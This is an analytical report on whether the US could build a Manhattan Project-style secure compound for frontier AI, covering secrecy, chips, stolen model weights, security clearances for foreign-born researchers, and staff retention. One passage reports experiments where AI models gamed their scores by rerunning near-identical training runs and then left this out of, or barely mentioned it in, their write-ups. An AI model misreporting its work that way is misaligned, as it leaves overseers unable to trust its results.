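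American papers on nuclear physics were withheld to protect the secret, but the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed their absence and correctly inferred that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start one too. The physicist Rudolf Peierls doubted that the letter alone would have been enough, since Stalin was also getting intelligence from Britain.

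The halt also came too late to hide the basics. In 1941, Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich used a paper by Peierls to calculate that a bomb would need 10 kilograms of uranium-235, an amount small enough for a practical weapon. After the war, the US government itself published a technical history, the Smyth Report, which helped the Soviets choose between methods.

AI companies are starting from a much more open position. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, in 2017, and for years afterward the leading laboratories described their methods in detail. OpenAI withheld the architecture and training methods of GPT-4 in 2023, and other developers have also become more secretive. Halting publication now could protect only unpublished work. It would also reveal less than the halt Flerov noticed, because everyone already knows these companies are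 building frontier AI and keeping secrets.

Staff who change companies take unpublished methods with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California law voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Manhattan Project physicists had few rival bomb projects to join. A compound that held one company's researchers would leave out many people who already knew some of that company's methods.

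### What a thief still lacks

A spy who stole the complete design of a plutonium bomb in 1945 still had no plutonium, which is made from uranium. Groves had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough of its own. In 1946 it found large deposits in its occupation zone in Germany. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project in some way, about half of them finding and mining uranium.

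Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Someone who learns an algorithmic secret still needs many thousands of them to train a frontier model with it. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China. Groves's uranium monopoly failed because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people started looking for it. New sources of advanced chips are harder to find, because making the best ones requires machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build, and copying its technology would take years.

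China is much better supplied with chips today than the Soviet Union was with uranium in 1945. Its companies make their own AI chips, buy foreign ones that export rules allow, and get others through smugglers. The United States leads in total computing power but is far from having a monopoly. DeepSeek has trained strong models despite the restrictions. Such a company could use a stolen method at once, without years of construction.

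Stolen methods can also make up for a shortage of chips. If a method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the thief can train the same model with half as many chips. By contrast, Fuchs's drawings saved the Soviets some false starts, but they still had to build the reactors.

Stolen model weights are a different case because the training is already finished. They are more like finished plutonium, except that they can be copied onto a drive. A thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer used to train it, at least for a modest number of users. Serving millions of people or running a huge number of AI researchers at once would still take a large data center.

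Spies may have saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb, but that is a poor guide to how much a theft from an AI company would help the thief. A thief who takes a method but has few chips may gain little, while one who takes the weights of a finished model and already has a data center may have almost nothing left to build.

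## Who would staff a compound, and could they be cleared to work there?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to the secure site. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each employ thousands. Someone would have to pick the few hundred, and many of the obvious choices could not get a US security clearance because they are not US citizens.

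### Headcounts then and now

Anthropic's total includes people who sell its models or draft its contracts, so it isn't a count of those who could lead research. But staffing at these companies changes quickly. Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of its present staff joined in the following 21 months. A list of essential researchers from June 2024, when Aschenbrenner published his essay, would now be badly out of date.

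Early estimates for Los Alamos were small as well. Oppenheimer first thought that 50 scientists and 50 technicians could do the job, and Groves tripled the figure to 300. The town had about 3,500 residents, including families, by the end of 1943, 5,700 a year later, and 8,200 at the end of 1945. Some of the growth came from the switch to implosion in the summer of 1944, which required more explosives experts and machinists than planned. The Army filled many jobs with soldiers who had technical training, about 1,800 of them by 1945.

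The Manhattan Project's production sites were far larger. Oak Ridge employed about 82,000 people in May 1945, and Hanford's construction force peaked at about 45,000 in June 1944. The Army's official history puts employment across the whole project in June 1944 at about 129,000, of whom 84,500 were construction workers.

A few hundred AI researchers would depend on many other people, including engineers who keep the computers running, technicians who replace failed parts, builders and guards. Anthropic told investors that it has "limited experience" managing data center projects at scale and needs to hire people who have more, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (2026). At RAND's Security Level 5, anyone who goes near the machines needs supervision, so a compound would have to vet or escort many of these workers too.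 The growth of Los Alamos is a good reason to distrust a first estimate of a few hundred, though it is a poor forecast for an AI campus because Los Alamos had to build bombs as well as design them.

### Where the researchers come from

None of the leading developers publishes a breakdown of its researchers by birthplace or citizenship. Harris and Harris quote an unnamed senior researcher at one of them, who put the foreign-born share at "well over 50%" and said that a "pretty high portion" of employees were Chinese nationals. This is one person's impression from 2025 or earlier.

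The think tank MacroPolo found a similar pattern among researchers with the strongest papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Of those working in the United States, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. The count includes university researchers, and a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born. According to an unofficial list that circulated online in July 2025, half of the 44 members of Meta's new superintelligence team came from China and three quarters were first-generation immigrants.

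Visa records cover much less of the workforce. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, the government approved 219 people to work at Anthropic on H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign specialists temporarily, according to Rahman's *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (2026). That number is equal to about 4 percent of the company's current staff. But foreign researchers can also work on other visas or as permanent residents, and many immigrants have become citizens. In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors about visa problems but doesn't say how many employees they could affect, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026).

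Eligibility for a clearance to work in a compound depends more on citizenship than on birthplace. A naturalized citizen can hold a clearance, although having relatives abroad may slow the investigation or lead to a denial. A permanent resident can't hold one, even after ten years in California. Immigrants normally have to be permanent residents for five years before they can apply for citizenship, and those from China and India often wait years for permanent residence. A researcher who arrived for a doctorate in 2018 and joined an AI company in 2023 may well still be a foreign citizen.

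### Clearances and Limited Access Authorizations

In 2025 the fastest 90 percent of new Top Secret clearances took an average of about eight months from start to finish, by the government's count. People who have lived in several countries or have close family abroad are likely to be among the slow cases, because investigators have to check records and interview people in those countries.

Officials can give someone an interim clearance within weeks if the first checks find no problems. But people with an interim clearance often can't enter a SCIF, and those with foreign relatives are less likely to get an interim clearance.

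Few AI researchers already have a security clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for cleared workers, expects demand for cleared AI specialists to surge and notes that most AI talent is in the private sector.

A non-citizen can sometimes get a Limited Access Authorization, which lets them see specified classified information. The rules for government contractors allow this only if the person has unusual skills that the work urgently needs and no suitable US citizen is readily available. The authorization goes no higher than Secret, one level below Top Secret, and doesn't cover intelligence information. It also covers only information that the United States could release to the holder's own country, which may be a minor problem for a British researcher but rules out almost everything for a Chinese one.

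The Harrises want to expand this program "aggressively" so that a national project could hire the best people from abroad. Unless the government also changed the rules, a larger program would admit more Canadians and Britons but still exclude the Chinese citizens who, the Harrises say, make up much of the workforce.

The Harrises also want a better clearance process. Several security professionals told them the present one is too slow and misses useful information. Investigators don't check the dark web or search foreign sources in the original language, for example, and a criminal record in one county may not come up after a person moves across the country. The Harrises propose that private firms run faster, more thorough checks, which the government would then certify.

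A president could avoid some of these limits by leaving the work unclassified and letting the compound set its own rules for admitting people. But its managers would still have to decide how to treat people with foreign relatives, and the intelligence agencies would be reluctant to share information about threats with staff without clearances.

### An example with 300 researchers

Suppose the government chooses 300 researchers for a compound that requires a Top Secret clearance. The following assumptions are for illustration:

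- 180 of them were born abroad, which is 60 percent.
- Half of those 180 have become US citizens. The other 90 have not, and 45 of these are Chinese citizens.
- Ten of the 210 citizens already hold the right clearance.
- The other 200 citizens apply. Investigators clear 80 of them within six months and another 100 later, while 20 are refused or give up.

Only the first assumption has direct evidence, and that evidence is limited. The fourth is a guess consistent with an average of eight months. The table also shows a second case, in which every citizen who gets a clearance has it within six months, and an expanded Limited Access Authorization program with looser rules admits 40 of the 45 non-citizens who aren't Chinese.

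| Researchers, out of 300 | Current rules | Faster clearances and more authorizations |
|---|---|---|
| Can start on day one | 10 | 10 |
| Can work there after six months | 90 | 230 |
| Can work there eventually | 190 | 230 |
| Can never work there | 110 | 70 |

Under the current rules, fewer than a third of the chosen team would be inside the compound after six months. The first ten would be there because they once needed a clearance for another job, which has little to do with their skill at building frontier AI.

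The number of researchers who could never enter depends mostly on how many of the immigrants have become citizens. About 150 of the 300 would be shut out if a quarter of the foreign-born researchers had become citizens, and about 70 if three quarters had. A government seriously planning a compound could get the true figure by asking the companies, and should do so before choosing a site.

Faster clearances would do most to shorten the wait, but they wouldn't help the 90 who aren't citizens. Faster naturalization might help them. An existing law lets the government waive residence requirements for up to five people a year who have made an extraordinary contribution to national security, and Congress could raise that limit. Congress could also let researchers start work before their background checks were complete, but that would give the people investigators know least about access to secrets.

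### Pressure on relatives

The Harrises argue that a project needs strict vetting because China can threaten a researcher's family. Intelligence professionals told them that the pressure escalates. Officials first restrict the health care or careers of relatives in China, and may then confiscate property, imprison relatives or make them disappear. They may also intimidate the researcher in the United States. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai is vulnerable too.

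A former national security executive described a power cut in Oakland that knocked out the internet at Berkeley. Chinese students in one dormitory reportedly panicked because they had to check in at set times and feared that a parent might not get medicine if they missed a check-in. The executive had apparently heard this through a counterintelligence unit, which had heard it from the student in charge of the dormitory. Because the story was passed along several times, it is weak evidence of how common such control is.

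The evidence is better for the general method of pressuring someone through relatives. In 2023 a Brooklyn jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official living in New Jersey return to China, in which the Chinese side pressured him through his relatives. He was a fugitive from a Chinese corruption case, though, rather than a scientist with secrets to hand over.

The best-known theft from an American AI developer didn't depend on threats. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer and Chinese citizen, copied files about the company's AI computers while setting up his own business in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Vetting for vulnerable relatives might have missed him, but close monitoring of what employees copy would have had a good chance of catching him.

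The Harrises also recommend monitoring. They think proper vetting includes asking detailed questions about family and travel, surveilling staff communications, and having staff hand over their phones and laptops for review. They concede that this would slow research and annoy researchers, and that some of the most capable people in American companies may be compromised. They describe this as a direct trade-off between security and depth of talent.

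### Screening by ancestry

Several former defense and intelligence officers told the Harrises that Chinese intelligence chooses targets by Chinese ethnicity rather than nationality. A vetter who accepts this might treat every researcher of Chinese ancestry as a higher risk. The Harrises call Chinese researchers invaluable to American AI and don't recommend a ban, but the argument could easily lead officials to impose one.

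The risk comes from having people or property within China's reach, and ancestry is a poor guide to that. Investigators can ask every applicant about such ties, and under current clearance rules they already have to consider foreign relatives and finances. A researcher whose great-grandparents left Guangdong may have nobody there whom China could threaten, while one of Irish descent may have parents-in-law in Beijing. A foreign intelligence service that knows vetters are suspicious of one ancestry can also recruit people of another. Of the five known Soviet spies at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, all of whom passed U.S. Army or British checks, only Klaus Fuchs was born abroad.

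Suspicion can also drive away people who have done nothing wrong. In 1999 the government charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, with mishandling nuclear secrets and held him in solitary confinement for nine months. Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologized for how the government had treated him. Asian American academic groups called for a boycott of the weapons laboratories.

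From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which began as a campaign against economic espionage and came to include cases against academics over undisclosed ties to China. Several of those cases collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 Chinese American scientists, published by Yu Xie and colleagues in 2023, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

A rejected researcher may also take valuable knowledge to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked on classified American projects during the Second World War. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a communist and took away his clearance. The government kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He then moved to China and led its early missile program.

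AI researchers who failed vetting could be in a similar position, since they already know their employers' methods. Those on work visas might have to leave the country soon after losing their jobs. They currently have 60 days, and the Trump administration has proposed ending this grace period, according to Rahman. Whoever ran a compound would need a plan for where the researchers they rejected went next. The Harrises agree that a project would face hard choices about people who don't pass, but they blacked out part of their advice on what to do.

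Private checks also raise a legal difficulty, because federal law normally forbids employers to dismiss someone for their national origin, except in jobs that require a government clearance the person lacks. The Harrises want the president to extend similar protection to companies that hire and fire on the basis of the new private checks. Such an order would give the firms doing the checking a great deal of discretion, and an employee who failed a check might have little chance to dispute the result.

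The Trump administration, whose officials would have to clear foreign researchers for a compound, is trying to make them more expensive to hire. In September 2025 it introduced a $100,000 fee for certain H-1B petitions, which courts have blocked for now, and it has proposed a separate fee of $103,265, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Anthropic told investors that immigration limits could make it harder to recruit and keep qualified staff. It also warned of "targeted immigration or visa actions" against its employees in response to its positions on AI policy.

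### Refugees and the British mission

The Manhattan Project could not have excluded foreign-born scientists without losing much of its scientific leadership. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had left Germany after the Nazis came to power. Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner were born in Budapest. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, in December 1942. He became an American citizen in July 1944.

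Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, did not trust all of its scientists. In 1942 he drafted a letter asking for Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, to be interned as an enemy alien. Secretary of War Henry Stimson refused, and Szilard kept working on the project.

Britain also sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos, several of them refugees. Otto Frisch, who was born in Vienna, became a British citizen within days so that he could go. He and Rudolf Peierls, another member of the mission, had shown in 1940 that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. Groves relied on British assurances that the mission's members were trustworthy, which let Fuchs in. The project could not have benefited from the refugees' work without accepting some risk of admitting a spy like Fuchs.

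Oppenheimer's clearance would have been doubtful under any ordinary process. His wife, his brother and his former fiancée had all been members of the Communist Party, and Army security officers objected to clearing him. In July 1943, four months after Los Alamos opened, General Groves ordered them to clear him without delay, regardless of the information they had, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Oppenheimer led the laboratory successfully, but the Atomic Energy Commission used the same associations to help justify withdrawing his clearance in 1954.

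Groves could do this because he had the authority to accept the risk himself and a war to justify it. A modern compound would need someone with similar power. Otherwise, its vetters would tend to refuse anyone they had doubts about, because clearing a spy could end their careers and nobody could prove that rejecting a gifted researcher had delayed the work.

This lesson only partly applies to a compound meant to keep China out, however. Most of the refugees hated the government they had fled and feared Germany. Some Chinese researchers in America feel the same way about the Communist Party, but many came for a better university or job, and they visit home. Their families are also more exposed than Bethe's was, since he had cut his ties with the German state and both his parents survived the war without any bomb program noticing them.

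### Soviet assignments

The Soviet Union could staff its bomb program without volunteers. The state decided where university graduates spent their first years of work, and party and government orders could move a scientist into the program at any time. After the war, Andrei Sakharov turned down two invitations to join nuclear research. In 1948 the government put him in a group working on the hydrogen bomb without asking him, and in 1950 it sent him to Arzamas-16.

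Even so, Soviet officials made exceptions for people they needed. Yulii Khariton was the scientific head of Arzamas-16 for more than 40 years, despite a family history that would have ended many careers. The Soviet government had expelled his father in 1922 and later sent him to a labor camp, where he died, and his mother had emigrated.

A compound could select its staff only from people willing to apply, because an American president can't assign people to work there. The Defense Production Act doesn't cover employment contracts, and the United States no longer has a draft. During the war, the draft brought many technicians into the Manhattan Project, including the spies Greenglass and Seborer.

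### Could AI do the work instead?

If AI could do most of the research, a compound would need fewer people and so fewer clearances. AI already speeds up the work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an assessment that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase.

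The evaluation group METR carried out that assessment with unusual access to Anthropic. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the central estimate.

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

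These are reports of AI helping a full staff. Two experiments tested how far AI gets with little or no help.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Owen and Bye asked two models to invent a method for improving an AI model after its main training. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized chips and no internet connection, much as it would inside an air-gapped compound. They compared the results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

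OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared results after a similar amount of time. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. The method from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Their reasoning showed that they recognized this. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its write-up. Newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of it, but still didn't match the original.

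In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues set a broader task. They took the main research questions from two papers that were not yet public and gave each to an AI agent. The agents had six days, $3,000 of credit for Anthropic's models, more credit for experiments, and full internet access. Each had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

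The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall. The agents had tested good ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and treated the failures as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws in the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the design. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

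Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach. But the scores were so low that these biases probably don't explain the result. Epoch also found a similar weakness in a test that used a numerical measure instead of graders.

Both experiments mainly used models that their developers have since replaced, and AI is improving quickly, but newer tests show the same pattern. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly on work that a computer can check, but METR's staff didn't find any of the model-designed evaluations useful.

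Epoch has also tried models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best model averaged 65 percent in October. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, tested in November, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The effect on staffing depends on how much of the work people still have to do. In a companion post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up part of a process. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does 80 percent of the work a hundred times faster, the project speeds up only about 4.8 times, because people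 still do the other 20 percent at the old pace.

A compound could use the same gain to employ fewer people. If AI took over 80 percent of the work of 300 researchers, about 60 could keep up the original pace, and they would be the people with the best judgment about which experiments to run and which results to believe. If they had the same mix of nationalities as the 300 in the example, 22 of the 60 could never enter under current rules, and losing each one would do more damage than in the larger team. A rival outside the compound would have similar AI tools and could hire those 22.

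### A laboratory without its employees

In June 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI commentator Andrew Curran discussed the more extreme possibility that a government might seize AI laboratories and run them without their employees. Anthropic lists nationalization among the risks in its filing and, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, calls talent "one of our most important advantages".

A government that seized a developer would get the weights, the code, the computers and the records of past experiments. It could probably keep the existing models running with engineers from cloud companies and the national laboratories.

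Building the next model would be much harder. Agents in a seized laboratory could read a frontier company's private records, which the agents in the two experiments couldn't see, and learn which ideas the company had tried and which had worked. That would help, but written knowledge of a working method wasn't enough for Fable 5. It didn't match the original score even when Owen and Bye gave it the full text of the paper on the human method.

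The misleading write-ups would be a bigger problem in a seized laboratory than they were in the experiment. Epoch's researchers caught the inflated results by going through the models' work and checking every claim. A government that had lost the laboratory's employees, including any who might have objected to the project, would have to find other experts who could do this checking and then get them cleared.

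## Would researchers move to a remote site and stay?

Harris and Harris concede that some researchers would refuse, since people used to life in downtown San Francisco may not want to move somewhere remote and live under close surveillance. But the Harrises write that many researchers consider superintelligence "a calling rather than a job", and they suspect that many of the best would work "even in an inconvenient, highly secure environment" rather than be left behind.

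The Harrises know many of these researchers, but they are guessing at what the researchers would do. They also report that most AI companies have a deep cultural aversion to anything more than token security. A researcher might agree to live in the desert but refuse to hand over a phone for inspection. Someone might also arrive motivated and want to go home after a year.

### Recruiting for Los Alamos

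Oppenheimer's recruits had the same doubts. In 1954 he recalled that the idea of "disappearing into the New Mexico desert for an indeterminate period" had disturbed many scientists and the families of even more. Most of those he spoke to came anyway. He wrote that they knew the bomb might decide the war and that the work would be part of history.

This is good evidence for the Harrises' view, although Oppenheimer was describing his own success in a letter defending his loyalty to the United States. He also had to compete for recruits with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where many of the best physicists, including Rabi, were already working on radar. But radar was war work too, and almost nobody was offering physicists a comfortable peacetime job.

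The Army let scientists bring their wives and children to Los Alamos, which made the move easier. Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Princeton, had a wife with tuberculosis, so Oppenheimer found her a hospital in Albuquerque, where Feynman could visit on weekends. The laboratory hired many of the wives as secretaries, technicians and teachers. About 80 babies were born in the town's first year.

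Families would be harder to satisfy at an AI compound. A researcher's spouse may be a surgeon, a lawyer or an engineer at a rival AI company, and a small desert town would have few jobs for them. If the spouse stayed behind, the researcher would have a strong reason to leave.

Los Alamos restricted its residents' contact with the outside world. They shared one mailing address, P.O. Box 1663 in Santa Fe, and left their letters unsealed for the censors. They couldn't tell relatives where they lived or have them to visit, and they had to report chance meetings with outside friends. The censors objected when Feynman's wife sent him letters in code, a game the couple enjoyed.

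Scientists could quit during the war, though few did. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. An AI researcher who joined a compound to beat China might likewise leave if China turned out not to be close.

Military service also kept people from leaving. A young civilian scientist who quit risked losing his draft deferment, and the technicians in uniform couldn't quit. By the time of Hiroshima, the Army had individually selected more than 3,600 scientific and technical soldiers for the whole project, according to a 1946 personnel history by the Manhattan District, the Army unit in charge. The Army also controlled where soldiers went after leaving the project, so that none would serve where the enemy might capture them.

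### The exodus after August 1945

Most of the scientists left Los Alamos as soon as the war ended. They thought their war work was complete, according to a history published by the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. *Los Alamos: Beginning of an Era* describes a "mass exodus" that began before the end of summer 1945. Universities that had lost staff to the war offered large salaries to get them back.

The drafted technicians wanted to leave too. Y-12's *Nuclear testing continues* recounts that many had been in college or graduate school when the Army drafted them and were eager to finish their degrees. Oppenheimer left in October. His successor, Norris Bradbury, wrote to General Groves several times during 1946 about the laboratory's loss of technical staff. In the first winter after the war, the town's water line froze and trucks had to haul water up the mesa. The staff shrank to roughly a third of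 its wartime peak.

The laboratory survived. Bradbury had agreed to run it for six months but stayed for 25 years. He persuaded enough people to remain by promising a permanent laboratory with basic research and better housing. Some who had gone back to universities returned as summer consultants.

The District's other laboratories had similar trouble. Scientists complained about pay and conditions, and in March 1946 a committee under the physicist F. Wheeler Loomis recommended higher salaries and more generous employment policies. The Manhattan District reports that the laboratories also poached one another's staff, which became a common complaint after wartime hiring controls ended.

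The main group of scientists lived at Los Alamos for less than two and a half years and knew the arrangement was temporary. A compound that had to stay ahead of China indefinitely couldn't offer its researchers an end date. Even if they built superintelligence, the government would probably want to keep the people who understood it.

### Turnover at Hanford and Oak Ridge

The production sites lost workers constantly, even during the war. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, took average monthly turnover rates from the Manhattan District's records. The table's last column shows how many of 100 workers would remain after a year if all were equally likely to leave in any given month.

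| Workforce | Average monthly turnover | Still there after a year, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford construction | 20% | 7 |
| Oak Ridge construction | 17% | 11 |
| Oak Ridge operations | 6.6% | 44 |

New arrivals tend to quit sooner than established workers, so a core of experienced workers probably stayed longer than the last column suggests. The averages also include the layoffs after the war. In late November 1945, construction turnover at Oak Ridge reached about 42 percent a month.

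Manhattan Project contractors made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, nearly five times the project's peak workforce, though they probably hired some people twice. Of the workers who left operations jobs at Oak Ridge, a little over 40 percent had been fired, even though firing them meant losing people with some training.

At Hanford, three construction workers resigned for every one the contractor dismissed. Of those who resigned, 26 percent gave illness as the reason, 19 percent were moving elsewhere and 14 percent had found another job. Only 7 percent blamed living conditions and 2 percent blamed wages, though some workers may have given a polite reason instead of the real one. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor there, described drunkenness, depression and nervous breakdowns in a 1986 interview, quoted in a reader's comment on Wellerstein's article. "It was almost like being in prison,"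 he said. Men and women lived in separate barracks, which sometimes split up married couples.

Pay mattered more than the 2 percent suggests. In August 1943 DuPont shortened the construction workweek at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and many more electricians and steamfitters quit because they were earning less. After Groves ordered a 54-hour week, turnover fell and recruitment improved. DuPont also offered mechanics with good attendance a bonus after three months, equal to the cost of their journey to Hanford, and the same amount again after six.

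The Manhattan District tried many other ways to keep workers. It built movie theaters, tennis courts, dance floors and bowling alleys, but admitted that they never fully replaced the "bright lights" of a city. Counselors interviewed people who were quitting and tried to change their minds or find them another job on the project. A worker who left while still needed could be refused a certificate and then, at least on paper, barred from other employment for 60 days.

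Secrecy made the problem worse, because managers couldn't tell workers why their jobs were important. Even Phil Gardner, who recruited for Hanford across seven states and traveled more than 100,000 miles, didn't know what the project was for, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Phil Gardner's Interview*. An AI compound would have an advantage, since everyone would know its purpose.

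Most of these figures describe builders, who expect to move on when a job ends. They suggest that a compound could struggle to keep the electricians and technicians it would need, but they provide little evidence about researchers with a deep interest in the work. Some wartime recruits stayed for a whole career. William Wilcox, a young chemist, came to Oak Ridge in October 1943 and worked at its uranium plants for 25 years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*. However, the gates were open for most of that time, and Oak Ridge had become an ordinary town.

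### The research that stayed in the cities

Groves never tried to move all the bomb research to remote sites. The American Institute of Physics guide *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* lists the Metallurgical Project in Chicago as running from 1943 to 1946, alongside Los Alamos. Its central laboratory had about 2,000 staff in mid-1944. Other scientists worked on uranium separation in Berkeley and New York until the end of the war.

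When Arthur Compton brought the plutonium research together in early 1942, he made people relocate, but to the University of Chicago rather than a remote site. Enrico Fermi and his group came reluctantly from Columbia. After Fermi's first reactor had run under the university's football stands, Compton's staff took the dangerous machine apart and rebuilt it in a forest preserve outside the city, but most of the scientists kept their homes in Chicago.

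Los Alamos had to be remote partly because its staff would be setting off explosives. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) calls isolation "perhaps the first requisite" for the site because the work was so secret. The planners also wanted a large testing ground, few people within 100 miles (for both safety and security), and a location far from any coast that an enemy might attack. Only the need for secrecy clearly applies to AI research, and an urban site with good walls and guards might provide much of that secrecy.

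Both Los Alamos and the Manhattan Project's city laboratories had spies, such as Clarence Hiskey in Chicago. Scientists in the cities could stay near their universities, students and families. A government that wanted to copy the project could therefore leave most AI researchers where they are and ask only a small group to move.

### Why people stayed at Arzamas-16

Soviet bomb scientists had even less choice about leaving Arzamas-16 than about coming. In the early years, staff could leave on official business but generally not on vacation. Barbed wire surrounded the town, and the secret police decided who could pass.

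Prisoners built much of the site. Sakharov later described long columns of them walking to work each morning with guards and dogs. The authorities worried that prisoners who had served their sentences would reveal where the laboratory was, so they exiled some to remote places such as Magadan, on the Pacific coast.

The scientists lived far better. Shops in the closed cities had food that people in neighboring towns couldn't buy, and the state provided good housing when much of the country was in ruins. After the first successful test, in 1949, the state gave Yulii Khariton a large cash prize, a car, a country house and free travel within the Soviet Union for his family. Junior scientists got smaller rewards, but they also had interesting work, excellent colleagues and some protection from the political campaigns that were ruining careers in other sciences.

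Many also believed in what they were doing. Sakharov wrote that he had regarded himself as "a soldier in this new scientific war". He stayed for 18 years, until officials barred him from secret work in 1968 because an essay of his had appeared abroad.

Low turnover in a town with a locked gate doesn't show that people wanted to stay, and it is hard to tell how many residents would have left if they could. But after the Soviet Union collapsed and the privileges shrank, many stayed and supported keeping the fence. By then they had homes, friends and pensions there, and the fence kept out crime. That attachment took decades to develop, so planners of a new AI compound couldn't rely on it.

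### China's restrictions on AI and chip staff

China now restricts some of its AI researchers without putting them in a closed city. The first widely reported case was at DeepSeek in March 2025. NDTV, citing the American technology news site The Information, reported that DeepSeek's owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the company or the government was behind this, or how many of DeepSeek's roughly 130 employees it affected.

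In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that the practice had spread to other private companies. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, employers were asking top researchers to hand in their passports because their work might involve state or commercial secrets, and it was often unclear whether this was company policy or official guidance. Some staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, but Information Age points out that Bloomberg's sources didn't say how widely the rule applied.

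The rules have since become stricter and more formal. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes regulations, in effect since September 15, that let China stop citizens from leaving if they break technology export rules and endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could define such offenses vaguely.

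Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission for even a short trip abroad. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk said it was unclear whether this applied to the families of everyone under restriction.

Nearly all of the many outlets that have repeated these stories rely on Bloomberg, The Information or the Wall Street Journal, which mostly quote unnamed people. The general picture is probably right, since the three reported similar restrictions separately and the September regulations are public. The number of researchers affected is unknown.

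The closest thing to a closed compound in these reports is a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen that develops chipmaking equipment. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), engineers there have built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells. The team includes former ASML engineers born in China, many of them recently retired. One engineer was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name, then recognized former colleagues who were also using aliases.

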